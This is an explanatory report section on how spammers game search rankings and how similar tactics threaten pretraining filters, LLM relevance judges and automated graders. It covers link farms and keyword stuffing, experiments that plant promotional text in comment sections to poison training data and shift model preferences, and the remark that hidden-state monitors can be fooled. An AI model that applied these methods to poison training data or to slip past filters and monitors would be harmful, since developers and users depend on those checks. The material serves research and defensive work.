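The probe failures in the previous section were accidental, but filters and probes can also fail because someone is trying to fool them. Web search has the longest record of this. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spamming as deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. By this definition, whether a page is spam depends as much on how pages are scored as on the page itself, so each new ranking method encourages a new kind of spam.

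### Counting words, then links

Early search engines judged relevance largely by counting words. The standard formula, TF-IDF, adds up a term for every word *t* that the page shares with the query:

relevance = Σ TF(*t*) · IDF(*t*)

TF is the share of the page's words that are *t*, and IDF is higher for words that occur in few documents. Suppose someone searches for "basalt". The word makes up 5 of the tile page's 25 words and 1 of the encyclopedic paragraph's 30. IDF is the same for both, so the tile page scores six times as high. Page owners can't control how rare a word is on the web, but they can easily repeat it on their own pages.

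Some spammers also targeted many queries at once by pasting in long lists of unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries. Others scattered keywords through copied news articles, which helped hide the repetition. Website owners could list keywords in meta tags, which are in the page's code but hidden from visitors. Spammers abused these tags so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave them little weight or ignored them, and honest authors lost a way of describing their pages. Google still prohibits keyword stuffing, and the example in its policies, a short paragraph that keeps repeating a phrase about app store credit, reads much like the tile page.

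Links looked harder to fake because they usually come from other people's pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents PageRank as a mechanical way to measure the human interest and attention that pages receive. A page scores highly if many high-scoring pages link to it. But a spammer can create the linking pages too. Suppose a spammer owns *n* pages that all link to one target, the target links back to each of them, and there are no other links to or from the group. Solving the PageRank equations gives

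score of target = (1 + *cn*) / ((1 + *c*)*N*)

where *N* is the number of pages on the web and *c*, usually 0.85, is the chance that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. The average page scores 1/*N*, so a thousand supporting pages give the target about 460 times the average score. Spammers could also get links from outside, for instance by posting comments on blogs or buying expired domains that other sites still linked to.

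Some researchers responded by looking for statistical oddities. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) used this approach in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* to find pages that exist only to mislead search engines. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) labelled 17,168 English pages by hand for *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* and found that 13.8% were spam. The share across the web was probably higher, because the crawler that collected the pages already avoided some spam.

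They tested simple measures of a page's text, such as the length of its title, the share of common words, and how much a standard program could compress it, since repetitive text shrinks more. Compression was the best single measure, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam. A classifier that combined all the measures caught 86.2% and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the legitimate pages.

Several of these measures resemble the hand-written rules in today's pretraining pipelines, which also check for repetition and common function words. Spam was more frequent among pages made up of very common word sequences, probably because some spam repeats itself, and among pages made up of very rare ones, probably because some spam is random text. A perplexity filter that keeps only the most predictable text would remove the random spam but let through the repetitive spam.

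Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt. For example, a spammer could raise a page's share of common words by repeating just one of them, so the team also measured how many different common words a page used. They called spam detection an arms race, but argued that even an imperfect detector is good enough if it makes effective spam more expensive than genuine content.

### From content farms to mass production

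In January 2011, Google had a new classifier that was better at detecting repeated spammy words on individual pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Next Target* (2011). A month later, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced an update that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and lowered the rank of sites that copied others or offered users little. Weintraub's *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (2011) identified the targets as content farms, which publish large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. A classifier that looks for repeated words would mostly miss these sites because their articles can be fluent and on topic.

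Google checked the update against data it hadn't used to build it, the sites that users of a browser extension had blocked. The update addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. By April, Google (2011) had begun to use data on blocked sites in the ranking itself, in some high-confidence cases. The data could then no longer serve as an independent check, and people had a reason to block their competitors' sites.

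By 2024 the main worry was mass-produced pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against producing content in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". The new policy broadened an older one on automatically generated content, because it wasn't always clear whether automation alone had produced a page. The broader policy depends on the purpose of the pages and their value to users, which are much harder to measure than repetition.

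Google announced two other policies at the same time, both about pages that benefit from a reputation someone else built. One covers buying an expired domain and filling it with poor content, an exploit that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had listed 19 years earlier. The other covers outside companies placing pages on a respected site to benefit from its ranking. A pretraining filter that trusted pages because of their web address would be vulnerable to both tactics.

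### A year of product searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", for about a year. They counted affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a visitor clicks or buys something. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a word-based formula to rank a fixed collection of popular web pages.

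| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing results | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo results | 41% |
| Google results, through the front end Startpage | 29% |
| ChatNoir results | 18% |
| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% |

ChatNoir, the crudest search engine, returned the smallest share of pages with affiliate links, and few spam sites. One explanation is that website owners optimise their pages for Google and Bing but have no reason to optimise for ChatNoir. Bevendorff and colleagues also note that ChatNoir may be worse at finding reviews, or have fewer of them to find. If the first explanation is right, a simple score can be more reliable than a sophisticated one when people profit from raising only the sophisticated one.

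In the commercial results, pages near the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average. The correlation between rank and number of affiliate links was −0.99, but it uses the average for each of the top 20 positions, so it can't predict where a single page will rank. Affiliate links also don't necessarily make a review dishonest.

Google's ranking updates reduced the number of affiliate links and made some spam sites disappear, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again between updates. Even so, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. The pages' vocabulary became less varied on all the commercial search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues think the year was more a constant battle, with gains and losses on both sides, than a steady decline.

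### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A small model shows why. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent, both average zero, and both have the same bell-shaped distribution. Neither is more likely than the other to be responsible for a high score, so by symmetry each accounts for half of it on average:

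expected quality given the score = score / 2

A page that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Selecting pages by score therefore still works, but expected quality rises only half as fast as the score. Stricter selection always raises average quality in this model, so the harm from over-filtering described earlier must have another cause, such as a loss of variety.

Gaming raises a page's error and leaves its quality unchanged. Suppose a page's score is its quality plus an error, each with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that keeps pages scoring above 1.81 keeps the top tenth, with an average quality of 1.24. Now suppose the owners of a tenth of all pages find a trick that adds 3 to their pages' scores, and that these pages are no better or worse than the rest. About 80% of them pass. They make up 47% of what the filter keeps, and average quality falls to 0.77. Quality falls because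 only some owners use the trick. If every page gained the same 3 points, raising the threshold to 4.81 would keep the same pages as before.

A real filter's error includes every bias that an outsider could exploit. The classifier trained on OpenOrca tended to give higher scores to short documents, so splitting a long page in two would probably have raised its score. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and some of that gain may be unrelated to how well the pages teach.

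Owners can also raise a score by improving the page. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) points out that search engine optimisation can make a site faster and easier for visitors to use. An owner who cares only about the score will either improve the page or exploit the scorer's errors, whichever costs less per point. Ntoulas and colleagues hoped to make spam more expensive than genuine content, which would in effect make exploiting those errors cost more than improving the page.

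### Who would profit from gaming a training filter?

A high search rank benefits a page's owner as soon as visitors arrive, and the owner can look up the rank, change the page and check again. Inclusion in training data brings no visitors, and the owner of one page among billions could hardly detect the page's effect on a model released months later. Someone selling basalt tiles therefore has little reason to care how FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores their page.

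The people with a reason to game quality scores are those who want to influence models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims: reaching a model's users by getting it to repeat particular claims or recommendations, and making the model itself worse.

The first aim already attracts some commercial interest. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that on 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in search. This suggests that website owners are trying to influence these answers, but not that they are targeting training data. A search engine's AI can draw on pages it has just retrieved, so an owner may see results quickly, much as with an ordinary search ranking.

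Public filters remove one obstacle to gaming. Anyone can download the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and score as many drafts as they like without publishing anything, which gives them faster feedback than a search engine would. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their data sources and tools, but add that researchers still have to find out how much this helps an attacker.

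A private filter gives no such feedback, but an attacker could practise on a public one and hope the result carries over. This should work better the more similar the two filters are. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers select largely different pages, so a page tuned to one may well fail the other. But classifiers that share an embedding model and reference texts rank pages almost identically, so a developer who follows a published recipe and keeps only the trained classifier private is still fairly exposed. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from running the filter to look for biases.

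Crawlers also collect pages written to rank well in search, and some of these probably score well on training filters even though they weren't written for that purpose. In Bevendorff and colleagues' study, highly ranked pages tended to be longer and easier to read, with more headings. A content farm's article on how frost damages stone tiles could do quite well on FineWeb-Edu's criteria, which allow advertisements and don't include accuracy.

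### Propaganda in pretraining data

Graf and colleagues asked whether text that outsiders add to public comment sections could end up in a pretraining corpus. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and simulated the additions without posting on live websites. They then ran the pages through the published filters from *Olmo 3*. Each percentage below is a share of what passed the previous stage.

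| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Added text survives extraction from the page | 71.9% |
| Page passes the hand-written rules | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in *Olmo 3*'s corpus, about half as much. The 0.13% is an estimate of what someone could affect if they could reach every page with comments, not of how much propaganda any existing corpus contains. The true figure may be lower, since some sites have protections against automated posting that the researchers couldn't see. Other developers' filters could give different results.

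The quality classifier, a fastText model that gives each document a single score, was the most lenient of the three filters. The additions averaged 37.5 words, which on a page of 1,000 words would be less than 4% of the input the classifier averages. The score therefore mostly reflects the rest of the page, and the classifier's leniency doesn't show that the added text would score well on its own. The team found no significant difference in survival between pages with planted text and the same kind of pages with their natural comments.

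Unlike in Goodhart's law, nobody has to raise the score here, because the planted text passes the filter as part of a decent page. A better measure of document quality wouldn't solve the problem, and might make it worse by scoring good host pages higher. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page over time.

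They also tested whether such text affects models, using pairs of competing companies. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained further as assistants, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3, and this training generally removed most of the effect in the larger models. These models are small by current standards, and the test measured which of two prepared answers a model preferred, which is a weaker effect than spontaneously recommending a company.

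### Do filters favour machine-written text?

If filters preferred machine-written text, spammers could raise their scores by using a language model. The evidence for such a preference is indirect. FineWeb-Edu scores rose after a language model rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, but the rise may partly reflect clearer writing. The rewrites were also all in one style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of sounding like an encyclopedia.

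A classifier may also prefer machine-written text because of its reference texts. DCLM's positive examples include a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, so its classifier could have learned phrases typical of language models. A fair test would compare human and machine texts with the same content, format and length. It should also include machine texts with almost no content, which a spammer could produce most cheaply.

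Bevendorff and colleagues say that highly ranked pages may be AI-generated, citing their simple and repetitive wording. But a person writing in a hurry could write the same way, so search results don't settle the question.

Developers also rewrite web pages to get more usable training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. A misleading page may end up as polished as an honest one, so a score that relies on style would no longer separate them.

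### Graders and rankers under attack

In the pages so far, nobody has tested whether opponents can raise a pretraining filter's score, but researchers have run similar tests on other automated judges. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a grader for medical exams. The grader turns each answer into a vector, finds the most similar human-graded answer, and copies its grade. It was almost perfect on real answers, with an F1 score of 0.98.

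The team then simulated students who don't know the answer. The table shows how often the grader wrongly marked their answers as correct.

| Simulated answer | Original grader | Trained on all three kinds | Trained only on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

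The grader was highly accurate on honest answers but could still be gamed. Training it on gamed answers helped a lot, even against the most successful of the three strategies when it had trained only on the other two. However, the simulated students never adapted to the retrained grader. Real students could try new strategies, as spammers did after each change to search rankings.

GPT-4 had different weaknesses. In samples of 100 answers of each kind, it wrongly accepted 11% of those that reused words from the question and only 1% of those that mixed right and wrong answers. If a developer required approval from two judges with different weaknesses, they would be harder to fool together than either would be alone.

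In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested search models and language-model judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a query. When they added the query three times to meaningless scrambled words, five embedding models ranked the resulting text first among millions of passages 23 to 48% of the time. Keyword stuffing, a technique from early web spam, still worked on these models even though they represent text with far more than word counts.

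GPT-4o gave a high score to at most 1% of irrelevant passages with added keywords or queries. But when the researchers added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave the passage full marks 53% of the time. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the passage still answers the question. The result is more worrying if the added sentence is an advertisement or a false claim, and models generally failed to penalise even hateful additions. As in the comment problem, one score for a whole text hides a bad part.

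Larger models were not generally more robust. Classifiers trained to detect the added sentences often failed too, especially on unfamiliar topics and styles. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

### Would an internal signal be harder to game?

A linear probe and a fastText filter use almost the same formula. Each multiplies a vector by a set of weights, so an edit that changes a document's vector from *h* to *h*′ changes the score, before any final rescaling, by

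change = *w* · (*h*′ − *h*)

In fastText, every word and word pair has a fixed vector, so it affects the score the same way whatever surrounds it. Someone with the classifier can look up which words help. In a language model, the hidden state depends on context, so a phrase from a geology textbook might raise the score of the encyclopedic paragraph but do nothing for the tile page, or even lower that page's score if the mismatch makes it look more like spam.

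GPT-4o resisted keyword stuffing, which supports the idea that context helps, but it was tested as a prompted judge, not a probe. The embedding models, whose scores come from a simple calculation on their vectors, are closer to a probe, and they did badly. Context-sensitive representations are therefore not enough, and the score also has to depend on what the context reveals.

An internal quality signal could help detect planted comments, because a model produces a hidden state at every token. A developer could score each passage separately and look for sharp drops. This should catch a crude advertisement underneath a good article, but it would probably miss a fluent false claim, since the available evidence doesn't show that quality directions track truth in ordinary web text.

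Keeping a quality scorer private can matter more than making it complex. Attackers would struggle to test text against a probe on an unreleased model, but a probe on an open model gives them the same offline feedback as a public filter. They could also use the model's gradients to estimate how small changes to the input would affect the score. Tamber and Lin recount that one gradient-based attack on embedding models often produced unnatural text, which perplexity filters can catch, but that attackers can easily get past these filters by choosing words more carefully.

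Probes also introduce errors of their own. If a probe relies on format or on the style of its training labels, as earlier results suggest it might, then copying that format or style is easier than writing a good page. Adaptive opponents can defeat monitors that read hidden states, and so can training a model to satisfy those monitors.

An internal signal would probably be most useful alongside other filters. Ntoulas and colleagues' combined classifier caught three times as much spam as their best single measure, and a page that fools fastText may not also fool a probe. A developer could also use the probe only to check the text that the filters keep, as Google first did with its data on blocked sites. A rise in the filters' scores but not the probe's would be a reason to look for gaming. Once the developer selected pages by the probe's score, people would have a reason to game that too.
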